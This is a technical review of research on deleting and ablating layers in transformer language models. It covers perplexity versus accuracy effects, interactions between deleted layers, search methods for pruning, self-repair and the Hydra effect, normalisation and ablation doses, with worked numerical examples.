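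He and colleagues also argue that the softmax amplifies the damage. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, deleting a layer left the vector of logits pointing in nearly the same direction, while the probabilities changed much more. For small changes, they derive

KL divergence ≈ ½ × variance of the changes in the logits,

where the intact model's probabilities weight the variance and the divergence uses natural logarithms. The formula itself is sound, but some of the apparent amplification may come from using cosine similarity on logits. If two tokens' logits change from −78 and −80 to −80 and −78, the cosine similarity is 0.9997, yet the top token has changed. The large offset that both logits share dominates the similarity.

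Even among tests that require no written answer, the ranking of deletion methods can reverse from one test to another. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layers and then fine-tuned it. When they removed the layers whose individual deletion raised perplexity least, the model scored 76% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but 34% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When they removed the last quarter of the layers instead, it scored 70% and 63%. Layers that seem unimportant for predicting text can therefore matter a lot for answering exam questions.

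### How one wrong token can spoil an answer

In a multiple-choice test, the intact and damaged models read the same prompt and make one choice. When they generate text, each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. In experiments by He and colleagues, the outputs of the two models were much more alike at the first step than later, when the models were also reading different text. The future-token test on Llama 3.1 70B kept the text fixed, so it left out this feedback. A late layer that has no effect on later positions in that test can still change the rest of the text by changing the token the model writes now.

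Shrestha and colleagues give an example from a model with missing layers. The problem required multiplying 32 chickens by 6 eggs a day and then by 7 days, which gives 1,344. The model set up the calculation correctly but wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got that wrong too. Even if it had done the second multiplication correctly, its final answer would have been wrong because of the first error.

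Such an error would barely change perplexity. If the probability of one crucial digit in a 300-token solution falls from 90% to 1% and nothing else changes, the loss on that token rises by 6.5 bits. The average loss over the solution rises by only 0.02 bits, so perplexity increases by about 1.5%.

Small error rates also add up over long answers. If each token has an independent chance ε of containing a fatal mistake, then

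chance of a correct answer of n tokens = (1 − ε)^n.

With ε at 0.1%, the chance of success is 99.9% for one token, 82% for 200 tokens and 14% for 2,000. A real model's chance may be higher, because it can sometimes correct a mistake, or lower, because one mistake can make others more likely.

Length is only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it predict only the first token of the answer to questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Deleting certain layers near the middle substantially reduced accuracy on 200 such problems, so these layers seem to help with the arithmetic itself. Other deletions damaged different skills. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made many more errors in closing brackets when it wrote code. Summaries of news articles stayed about as good after most single deletions, so testing a model on the text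 it generates doesn't always reveal that a layer is missing.

Deleting layers does more damage to long reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B in order of lowest Block Influence. Accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. Wang and colleagues also describe a collapse after one deletion, but in their more detailed tests, Qwen3-8B without one layer still improved when given more reasoning tokens, and the clear breakdown came after two or three deletions. A smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, was already badly impaired after one.

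Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops, which Wang and colleagues defined as repeating the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. Deleting one layer chosen by Block Influence raised the share of s1.1-7B's answers that looped from 30% to 83%. Fine-tuning removed almost all the loops but did not restore the models' ability to benefit from longer reasoning, so the loops were not the only problem. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports a related failure in models that lost individual weights rather than layers: they tended to keep writing instead of committing to an answer, and quadrupling the length limit helped little.

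### What a small effect shows

If deleting one layer barely changes an outcome on a given text, the rest of the model can produce nearly the same outcome there without it. This doesn't show that the layer did nothing in the intact run, or that researchers can safely delete two such layers together.

A layer with a small average effect can still revise many individual predictions. At the top of the range that Lad and colleagues found, one top token in 20 changed, or about ten in a 200-token passage. Such changes may not affect accuracy at all. If a layer corrects 3% of predictions and spoils another 3%, deleting it leaves accuracy unchanged, even though the top token changes in 6% of cases.

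To find out whether a layer revises predictions, researchers need to compare the model's outputs with and without the layer, token by token, and count the predictions it corrects separately from those it makes wrong. If almost no top tokens change, the layer rarely determines the top token while the rest of the model is intact.

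## Deleting several layers and measuring their interaction

Deleting layers one at a time can't show whether a model needs at least one of two layers, because the other is always still there. To find out, researchers delete both and compare the damage with that of the single deletions. If C(A) is the rise in the model's loss when layer A is missing, then

interaction of A and B = C(A and B) − C(A) − C(B).

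The interaction equals the damage from deleting layer A when layer B is already missing, minus the damage from deleting A when B is present. A nonzero interaction therefore means that A's importance depends on whether B is present. The interaction can be large even when neither layer responds to the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that only Rome, the right answer, and Athens compete. If m is Rome's logit margin over Athens, then

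loss = ln(1 + e^−m).

The margin starts at 0, and two layers each add 3 to it, whatever the other does.

| Layers present | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.002 |
| One | 3 | 0.049 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.693 |

Deleting one layer raises the loss by 0.046 if the other layer is present and by 0.645 if it has been deleted, about 14 times as much. The interaction in loss is 0.598. But the interaction in margin is zero, because each deletion lowers the margin by 3 points and deleting both lowers it by 6. The two results differ because the loss barely changes while Rome is far ahead and changes quickly once the two tokens are close.

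Opposition between layers can also make one layer's importance depend on the other. Suppose instead that the margin starts at 2, layer A adds 4 and layer B subtracts 4. If B is present, deleting A raises the loss by 2.00, because the margin falls from 2 to −2 and Athens becomes the more likely answer. If B is missing, deleting A raises the loss by only 0.12, because the margin falls from 6 to 2. As before, neither layer responds to the other, and the interaction in margin is zero.

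The table compares these two cases with three in which B does respond to A.

| What the layers do | Starting margin | Interaction in margin | Interaction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.598 |
| A adds 4, B subtracts 4 | 2 | 0 | −1.876 |
| A adds 3, B adds 3 only if A is missing | 0 | 3 | 0.645 |
| A adds 3, B adds 3 only if A is present | 0 | −3 | −0.046 |
| A adds 4, B subtracts 4 only if A is present | 2 | 4 | 0.124 |

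Two independent layers that each add 3 have an interaction in loss of 0.598, almost the same as the 0.645 for a layer and its backup, so the loss alone can't distinguish these two cases. A layer's importance can depend on its neighbours because of the metric, because another layer can do the same work, or because another layer opposes it.

The margin can also mislead, because when a deletion shrinks the residual stream, the final normalisation scales up every remaining contribution. Researchers can avoid this by reusing the normalisation scale from the run with no layers deleted.

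### Interactions that come from the metric

KL divergence from the intact model creates interactions of its own. For small changes, it is roughly half the variance of the changes in the logits. Suppose that deleting A changes the logits by x, deleting B changes them by y, and deleting both changes them by x + y. Then

interaction in KL ≈ ½ Var(x + y) − ½ Var(x) − ½ Var(y) = Cov(x, y).

If the two deletions have the same effect on the logits, deleting both layers produces four times the divergence of deleting one, not twice. If the effects are exactly opposite, deleting both produces no divergence.

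Perplexity is e raised to the average loss (in natural logarithms), so when increases in loss add, the corresponding factors in perplexity multiply. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Deleting layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, respectively. The table compares the results of joint deletions with two predictions based on these figures.

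| Layers removed | Measured rise | Single rises added | Single rises multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 11.8% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 22.3% | 17.0% | 18.0% |

Garcia attributes the extra damage to later layers receiving disturbed inputs. But multiplication alone accounts for about a fifth of it. Some of the rest could come from the shape of the loss curve, as in the example with two independent layers. Separating these causes would require margins for individual tokens.

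### The argument from mismatched inputs

An early argument about joint deletion came from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. If the layers' additions to the stream were numerous and independent, a model could lose a few of them without much harm. But each layer computes its addition from the stream it receives. Deleting the n layers from l onwards gives layer l + n the input h(l) instead of h(l+n). Gromov and colleagues expected this mismatch to be very damaging unless

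h(l+n) ≈ h(l).

They also expected deletions near the start to do more harm, because more of the remaining layers would receive altered inputs.

For a chosen n, they therefore found the run of n consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, deleted it, and repaired some of the damage with a little fine-tuning. Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on MMLU until 45% to 55% of their layers were gone. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Beyond these limits, accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing.

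Gromov and colleagues took the abrupt fall in accuracy to mean that essential knowledge survives until a critical number of layers is missing. But accuracy could also fall abruptly if every deletion did the same damage. For example, if the right option leads by 3.5 points and each deletion cuts that lead by 1 point, the model's answer stays right for three deletions and becomes wrong at the fourth. The fine-tuned models' loss on web text fits this explanation, since it rose slowly and steadily through the point where their accuracy collapsed.

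The argument from mismatched inputs has the same main weakness as similarity scores, because a small change in the residual stream can determine the model's prediction. The method also considers only consecutive layers, so it can't find a better set of layers to delete spread across the network.

### Why adding up single-layer costs misleads

Many later methods score each layer separately and remove those with the lowest scores. This assumes that a lower total score means less damage to the whole model, which *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) calls error monotonicity. The paper disproved this assumption with one example in Llama 3 8B. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.54 on Wikipedia text, and one set of deletions raised it to 188.01. Removing still more of the model on top of those deletions lowered perplexity to 24.39. Perplexity also fell on two sets of web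 text.

If the scores are non-negative, deleting additional layers can't lower the total score. Adding up the scores therefore can't predict this improvement.

In the example of opposing layers, deleting A lets B's subtraction put Athens ahead of Rome, and deleting B as well puts Rome back ahead. But the same pattern could appear even if B opposed nothing in the intact model. B's output might be harmful only because deleting A gives it inputs unlike any in training. We can't tell from the perplexities alone which explanation is right.

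Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, report a more typical case, the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They removed 31 of its layers one at a time, and for 21 of them perplexity rose by less than 0.5 points. The smallest rise was 0.22. To choose sets of layers to remove together, they introduced a small error at the start of the network and measured how much each layer changed the ratio of the error's squared size to the stream's. They then removed the layers that changed this ratio least. The table compares the resulting perplexities with those from Block Influence and from the best sets that Basu and colleagues report.

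| Layers removed | Chosen by change in error | Chosen by Block Influence | Best set reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 6.13 | 6.30 | 6.02 |
| 4 | 7.92 | 8.45 | 7.01 |
| 6 | 10.67 | 15.47 | 8.75 |
| 8 | 14.62 | 23.75 | 11.61 |

Removing any one of 21 layers raises perplexity by at most 0.5. If these rises added up, removing any eight of those layers would give a perplexity below 9.5, but even the best reported set of eight reached 11.61. Multiplying the rises instead of adding them moves the limit to about 11.0, so much of the excess could come from how perplexity is defined. The actual prediction would be lower under either method, however, because some of these layers raise perplexity by much less than 0.5.

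Basu and colleagues describe the last column as an exhaustive search. For eight layers, that would mean testing about 7.9 million sets, which would take nine days even at a tenth of a second per set. If the search was not exhaustive, a better set may exist, and the interaction would then be smaller than it seems.

Lower perplexity didn't mean higher accuracy. Removing the four layers chosen by Block Influence gave higher perplexity than removing the four chosen by the change in error, but also higher average accuracy on four benchmarks (68.2% compared with 65.1%).

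### Ranking once or after each deletion

The simplest way to allow for interactions is to delete the least important layer, measure the remaining layers again in the reduced model, and repeat. Garcia compared this with ranking the layers only once, using two versions of the SLEB pruning method. Both rank layers by how much deleting each one damages the model's performance on a sample of text. The table shows the rise in perplexity.

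| Model | Layers removed | Ranked once | Ranked after each deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2 | 63.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5 | 752.6% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 3.7% | 7.3% |

In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layer 2 or layer 3 alone raised perplexity less than deleting any other layer, with a rise of only 5.3% for layer 3. Ranking the layers once therefore led to deleting both, which raised perplexity by 63.2%. Ranking them again after deleting layer 3 showed that deleting another early layer would be destructive, so layer 14 was deleted instead. Layers 2 and 3 may be able to perform the same function, or later layers may be able to tolerate one disturbed input but not two.

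In Qwen3-8B, re-ranking the layers after the first deletion did worse than ranking them once. Re-ranking removed layers 17 and 18, while the single ranking removed 15 and 20. Re-ranking never restores a deleted layer, so a good first choice can lead to a poor pair. However, the comparison may not be reliable. SLEB chose layer 17 when it removed only one layer, so a single ranking should have removed layer 17 too, and the two results may come from different runs.

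Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Hopscotch*, found a smaller benefit from repeated ranking when they removed only attention sublayers. After nine removals, the average loss was 0.2765 when they ranked the sublayers once and 0.2247 when they ranked them again after each removal. Repeated ranking allowed two more removals before the loss reached a level similar to that of the single ranking. But *Hopscotch* also trains factors that rescale the outputs of the remaining sublayers after each removal, so some of the difference may come from this training and not from a better choice of sublayers.

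### Searching over sets

The choice of which layers to remove together can greatly affect the result. When Basu and colleagues removed three random sets of four layers from Mistral 7B, perplexity ranged from 8.7 to 134.7. Researchers can rarely test every set, so they search for sets whose removal does little damage.

Sieberling and colleagues start from the best of several random sets of components to remove. At each step, they make copies of the current set, and in each copy they restore one removed component and remove another of the same type. They score all the copies by KL divergence from the intact model on a small amount of text, then score the most promising ones on more text. A copy replaces the current set only if it scores better. Unlike repeated ranking, this search can restore a component it removed earlier.

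To check the search method, they grouped the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B into 16 pairs of adjacent layers and tested all 8,008 ways to remove six pairs. The search found the best combination after 56 evaluations. This suggests that, despite the interactions between layers, making small improvements usually leads towards a good set of layers to remove. But the check covered only one model, and pairing the layers made the search much easier.

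On Mistral 7B, four earlier scoring methods failed once they had removed more than 31% of the model, while the search found working versions with half of it removed. Part of this advantage comes from treating attention and feed-forward sublayers separately, which gives the search more sets to choose from.

Another option is beam search, which keeps several promising sets of layers at each step and extends all of them. Garcia kept three sets at a time in GPT-2 Medium. With three layers removed, perplexity rose by 13.1%, compared with 21.6% for a greedy method that took the best-scoring layers in order. The beam search measured the perplexity of each set, whereas the greedy method ranked layers by how similar they were to their neighbours. Interactions between deleted layers can't explain the whole gap, because beam search already gave a smaller rise with only one layer removed (4.8% against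 5.6%).

In the sets that the beam search found, removing layer 16 alone raised perplexity by 4.8%, and removing layers 2 and 16 together raised it by 6.5%. Removing layer 2 therefore added less than 2 percentage points once layer 16 was gone. Removing layers 2 and 3 together, however, raised perplexity by 63.2%, so no single importance score for layer 2 could describe both results.

A search can also overfit if it chooses layers using the text it is tested on. When Garcia removed five layers from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 20.9% if beam search chose the layers using the test text, and by 30.0% if it used separate text. Choosing layers by ranking them again after each deletion, using the same separate text, raised perplexity by 32.3%. Chance could explain the difference between this result and beam search's 30.0%.

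### Removing consecutive layers

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) studied deleting several layers together from models trained for it in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. Their method, LayerDrop, randomly skips layers during training, each with a probability of 20% in most of their experiments. They then cut a 16-layer language model to 8 layers. Removing every other layer worked almost as well as searching for the best eight to keep or learning which ones to remove. Removing consecutive layers hurt performance, especially when they were the first or last half of the model.

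Fan and colleagues explain that a model without its first half can't process the input properly, and one without its last half can't turn the result into a prediction. On this account, the damage comes from losing a whole stage of processing. Their model was trained with LayerDrop, which skips some layers during training, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models. A model trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after similar cuts.

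Spacing also helped in GPT-2 Medium. When Garcia removed five layers chosen by Block Influence, requiring more distance between them reduced the rise in perplexity from 109.1% to 43.7%. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers 15, 17, 18, 19 and 20 raised perplexity by 45.4%, while removing the more widely spaced layers 17, 21, 26, 28 and 30 raised it by 55.1%. The two sets share only layer 17, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, but a rule against removing neighbouring layers would have excluded the better set.

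### Replacement, interchange and averaging

Researchers often call two layers redundant because they seem to do the same thing. Garcia distinguishes four tests of this.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a small effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, so that the copied layer runs twice | One layer can stand in for the other |
| Interchange | Swaps the positions of the two layers | Their order matters little |
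| Deletion | Skips one layer | The rest of the model can manage without it |
| Averaging | Averages the two layers' weights and uses the result in both places | The weights are compatible |

For replacement and interchange, Garcia measures the KL divergence between the intact and altered models. Either layer can replace the other, and the replacement score is the larger of the two divergences.

The tests can give very different results. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement score was only 0.036, but averaging their weights gave a divergence of 1.85, about 51 times as large. Two layers can have similar effects even when their weights produce those effects in incompatible ways.

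Even a low replacement score doesn't show that one layer performs the other's function. Replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 raised perplexity by 6.6%, whereas deleting layer 5 raised it by 5.1%, so the copy was slightly worse than having no layer there. The replacement score may have been low simply because the model depended little on layer 5.

A low interchange score, like the swaps by Lad and colleagues, suggests only that the two layers are independent, not that either is unnecessary. Garcia argues that the weaker of two such layers should be fairly safe to remove, but acknowledges that the scores don't guarantee it.

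How useful these scores were for choosing layers depended on the model. The table shows how much perplexity rose after removing the layers chosen using each score.

| Model | Layers removed | Selected by interchange | Selected by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 85.0% | 84.7% |

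Garcia links the difference to the replacement scores. In Llama, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement score below 0.05, while none of the 102 pairs tested in Qwen fell below 0.10. But the interchange method's advantage in Qwen is smaller than it appears in the table, because the method could choose only from layers 15 to 21. Without that restriction, deleting the layers it chose caused 15.3% and 55.1% degradation, which is still much better than replacement.

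The replacement score nevertheless predicted the harm from single deletions in Qwen better than the interchange score did (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62 across pairs). But a score can rank layers well overall and still select poor ones to prune, because the correlation covers all the layers, whereas pruning depends on identifying the few whose removal does the least harm. Deleting layer 32, which the replacement score ranked first for removal, degraded performance by 11.2%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17, the interchange score's top-ranked layer.

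### Averaging over many sets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, summarise a layer's importance across many combinations of other layers. Let v(S) be the model's performance when only the layers in S are present. Imagine adding the layers one at a time in some order and recording how much each improves performance when it joins. Then

Shapley value of layer l = average over all orders of [ v(S with l) − v(S) ],

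where S contains the layers added before l. In the example of two layers that each add 3 to the margin, a layer reduces the loss by 0.645 if it joins first and by 0.046 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.345. The two values add up to 0.691, the cost of deleting both layers.

*All for 1-Bit* (2026) explains that a layer's Shapley value equals the damage from deleting that layer alone only if the layer contributes the same amount in every combination. Because the value is an average, it includes the interaction between layers but doesn't show it. If deleting either of two layers did 0.345 of damage whether or not the other was present, their Shapley values would match those in the example, but deleting one of them would do about 7.5 times as much damage as deleting one layer in the example.

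Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that 32 layers form about 4.3 billion subsets. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the computation by removing at most four layers at a time and concentrating on nearby layers. The four-layer limit makes the values too high because it leaves out heavily damaged models, in which removing one more layer makes almost no difference. Concentrating on nearby layers gives less information about interactions between distant ones, such as layers 2 and 16 of GPT-2 Medium.

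*TACTICL* (2026) tests every combination of layers, instead of a sample, in TabPFNv2, a small transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The layers' importance values varied so much across 47 datasets that no single order for deleting layers suited every dataset. Even when calculated exactly, a layer's importance can therefore depend on the data as well as on the other layers.

Limiting the number of missing layers makes sense for studying how predictions change with depth, whatever its effect on the Shapley values. When half the layers are missing, most of the remaining ones receive unfamiliar inputs. Measuring their contributions under those conditions may help in choosing which layers to prune, but it provides little evidence about what they do in the intact model.

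## Telling compensation from an effect of the ablation

When researchers ablate a component and the output barely changes, later components may have compensated for the loss, or the final normalisation may have restored part of the lost score without any component responding. The result also depends on the value that researchers put in place of the original output. When later components do respond, they may be opposing a weaker signal than before, as layer C did in the Colosseum example, rather than taking over the ablated component's work.

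### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of an ablation is the change in a token's score when every later component keeps its output from the intact run. The total effect is the change when the later components run again on the altered stream:

direct effect = score with the component replaced and later components held fixed − intact score

total effect = score with the component replaced and later components recomputed − intact score.

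Write a for the component's original output, a′ for its replacement, u(t) for the unembedding's vector for token t, and S for the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. If S also keeps its intact value, then

direct effect = (a′ − a) · u(t) / S.

An ablation removes what the component itself added to the score, and it also deprives later components of anything they would have read from it. We would therefore expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. If it is smaller, something after the component made up for part of the loss. The difference is

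self-repair = total effect − direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 points to Rome's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3 points.

Self-repair is a net figure. If one later component compensates by 0.3 points and another does 0.3 points worse because it depended on the head's output, self-repair is zero, although both components responded to the ablation.

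### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the score of the model's top token. They ablated a sublayer by replacing its output with the one it produced on another prompt. They repeated this with 15 different prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

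For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of layer 20's attention sublayer to the top token, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

The late feed-forward sublayers, many of which lower the top token's score in the intact model, still lowered it after the ablation, but by less.

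McGrath and colleagues measured the whole response by adding up the changes in the direct contributions of all later sublayers. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention accounted for more of the response when the ablation was early, and feed-forward sublayers accounted for more when it was late. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from feed-forward sublayers that lowered the token's score less than they did without the ablation.

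Chinchilla 7B's developers trained it without dropout, so the earlier explanation that dropout teaches models to cope with missing parts can't apply to it.

McGrath and colleagues also pointed out that two quite different circuits can produce a small total effect. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which an early component adds 3 points to Rome's score and a later one responds to its removal.

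| | Later component, intact | Rome's score, intact | Later component after the ablation | Rome's score after the ablation | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The self-repair is 2 points in both cases. In the erasure case, the later component was already subtracting from Rome's score and stopped when the early component was removed. In the backup case, it did nothing until the early component was removed. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the direct and total effects alone, so they also have to measure the later component in the intact run.

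### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole sublayer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads on text like the models' training data (a million tokens for Pythia-1B). They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most.

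Many late heads showed self-repair in models from several families, including GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. After the same head was ablated, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token's score rose. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the total effect.

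Self-repair also appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the attention and feed-forward sublayers of each layer run in parallel, so neither kind of sublayer comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation could have restored the score.

### How normalisation restores a score

Suppose the final stream has a component of 6 along Rome's unembedding vector, which has length 1, and a perpendicular component of 8. The stream's length is √(36 + 64) = 10. If the normalisation divides by this length, Rome's score is 6/10 = 0.60.

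If we now ablate a head that supplied half of the 6, and still divide by 10, the score is 0.30. But the stream's length is now √(9 + 64), or 8.54, so the actual score is 3/8.54, or 0.35. The score falls by about one sixth less than expected, even though no other component responded to the ablation.

The general formula, where S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation, is

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × intact score + (S/S′) × direct effect.

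It assumes that no later component changes. When the stream shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1, so everything left in the stream contributes more to the score. In the example, the intact score rises by 0.10 and the head's direct effect goes from −0.30 to −0.35, so the total effect is −0.25.

The score can even rise when we remove a head that supported the token. Suppose the head had added 1 along Rome's direction and 4 at right angles to it. Removing it leaves 5 and 4, with a length of 6.40, and Rome's score rises from 0.60 to 0.78. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they set the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero. Logit margins grow by the same factor, so they have the same problem.

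How often the residual stream shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most when the replacement was the head's output on other text, 99% when it was the head's average output, and 100% when it was zeros.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Their introduction gives this figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it by dividing by the direct effect. They also clipped the shares, counting negative ones as 0% and those above 100% as 100%, because the raw ratios are sometimes enormous. Clipping limits the influence of extreme values but can bias the average. If the true share were −60% on half of the tokens and 60% on the other half, the average would be zero before clipping and 30%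 after it. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as evidence that normalisation has this effect, and it is too uncertain to use as a correction factor.

### Units that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also looked for the feed-forward units behind the response. They ablated a head just before the last feed-forward sublayer of Pythia-160M and identified the unit whose contribution rose most for each token. That unit's contribution was usually negative in the intact model and less negative after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure, and it matches the erasure case in the table.

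A few units could have a large effect. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 units each, the strongest one restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. However, the strongest unit is the one with the largest of thousands of changes, and smaller changes in other units partly cancelled its effect. The strongest units also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

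They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Replacement values as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one and that earlier studies missed it by not controlling the strength of the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Athens".

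If a unit has the value a on the statement being tested and a′ on its partner, and m is halfway between them, then replacing its value with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives the unit the value it has on the opposite statement. The table shows where common replacements fall on this scale for two invented pairs, assuming the unit's average over the dataset is 4.

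| Replacement | Values 6 (true) and 2 (false), dose on the true statement | Same pair, dose on the false statement | Values 5.5 (true) and 4.5 (false), dose on the true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 2 | −10 |
| Dataset average | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Value on the partner | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Setting the unit to zero removes its output but not the information about which statement is true. On the true statement in the first pair, zeroing pushes the unit past the value for a false one. On the false statement, it doubles the original signal. The average is neutral for the first pair but not for the second, whose two values are close together and both above the average.

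In the four models, replacing a unit's value with the average gave doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. The dose is no more consistent when the replacement is the unit's value on a randomly chosen statement. If that statement has the same truth value as the original, the dose is near 1 and little changes, but if it has the opposite truth value, the dose is near −1.

Ahmad and colleagues treat doses between −1 and 1 as the natural range. A dose outside this range is large compared with the difference between the two statements, but the unit's value may still be ordinary. In the second pair above, the average of 4 gives a dose of −2, though the unit may often take values near 4 on other statements.

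When two interventions change a component's output by different amounts, the results can look like self-repair even if no other component responds. Suppose two components each add 2 points to Rome's lead over Athens, and each would subtract 3 on a prompt about Athens. Removing one leaves Rome ahead by 2, but replacing it with its value from the Athens prompt puts Athens ahead by 1. Someone who saw that the replacement changed the answer and the removal didn't might conclude that the model had repaired itself after the removal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases of this kind with no repair mechanism.

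### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues began by finding the units that carry the verdict, which they call the core. The core was one feed-forward unit in Llama-3-8B and two each in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the core's values with those from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

They then changed the dose on the core and measured how later components contributed. A component's contribution E is the margin the model loses when that component takes its value from the opposite statement, under the same dose. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they describe it with a straight line:

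E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how strongly the component's contribution depends on the core, and "own" is its contribution when the core gives no information about the verdict. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict less when the core supports it more. A component with a positive slope is a relay.

For one unit in the last layer of Mistral, on true statements, own and γ are both about −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 at a dose of 0 and 0 at a dose of −1. The measured values were −0.77 in the intact model and 0.02 at a dose of −1. On this account, the unit already opposes the core in the intact model, and the ablation only reduces the signal it opposes. A researcher who removed the core's signal would see the unit's contribution rise by 0.4 points and might call it repair.

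Of 81 later components whose fixed outputs favoured or opposed words for truth or falsehood, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have stronger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The response therefore depends on connections the model learned in training.

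Normalisation can't explain the main pattern, because several counterweights changed from opposing the right verdict to supporting it at high doses, and rescaling by a positive number can't change a sign. Ahmad and colleagues checked three components for the effect of normalisation and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. They caution that this check covered only swapped values, not deletion, which is more likely to shrink the residual stream.

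The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two doses in between, but interpolating between neighbouring measurements fitted about four times better. The average response is gradual and may be slightly curved. Because it is averaged over hundreds of statements, it would also look gradual if a component switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each statement.

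The amount of repair also varies between models. When the core took its values from the opposite statement, one counterweight in Gemma restored 17% to 25% of the lost margin. In Llama, removing the most prominent counterweight under the same conditions reduced the remaining margin on true statements by less than 2%. A standing opposition may therefore exist in every model but not always be large enough to matter.

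### Opposition or backup?

A negative slope doesn't always mean that a component opposes the verdict in the intact model. For another Mistral unit, own is 0.095 and γ is −0.093, so the line gives it a contribution of only 0.002 in the intact model, but 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues count this unit as a counterweight, but it behaves like the backup in the earlier table, except that its contribution rises gradually as the core's signal weakens. Its connection to the core already exists in the intact model.

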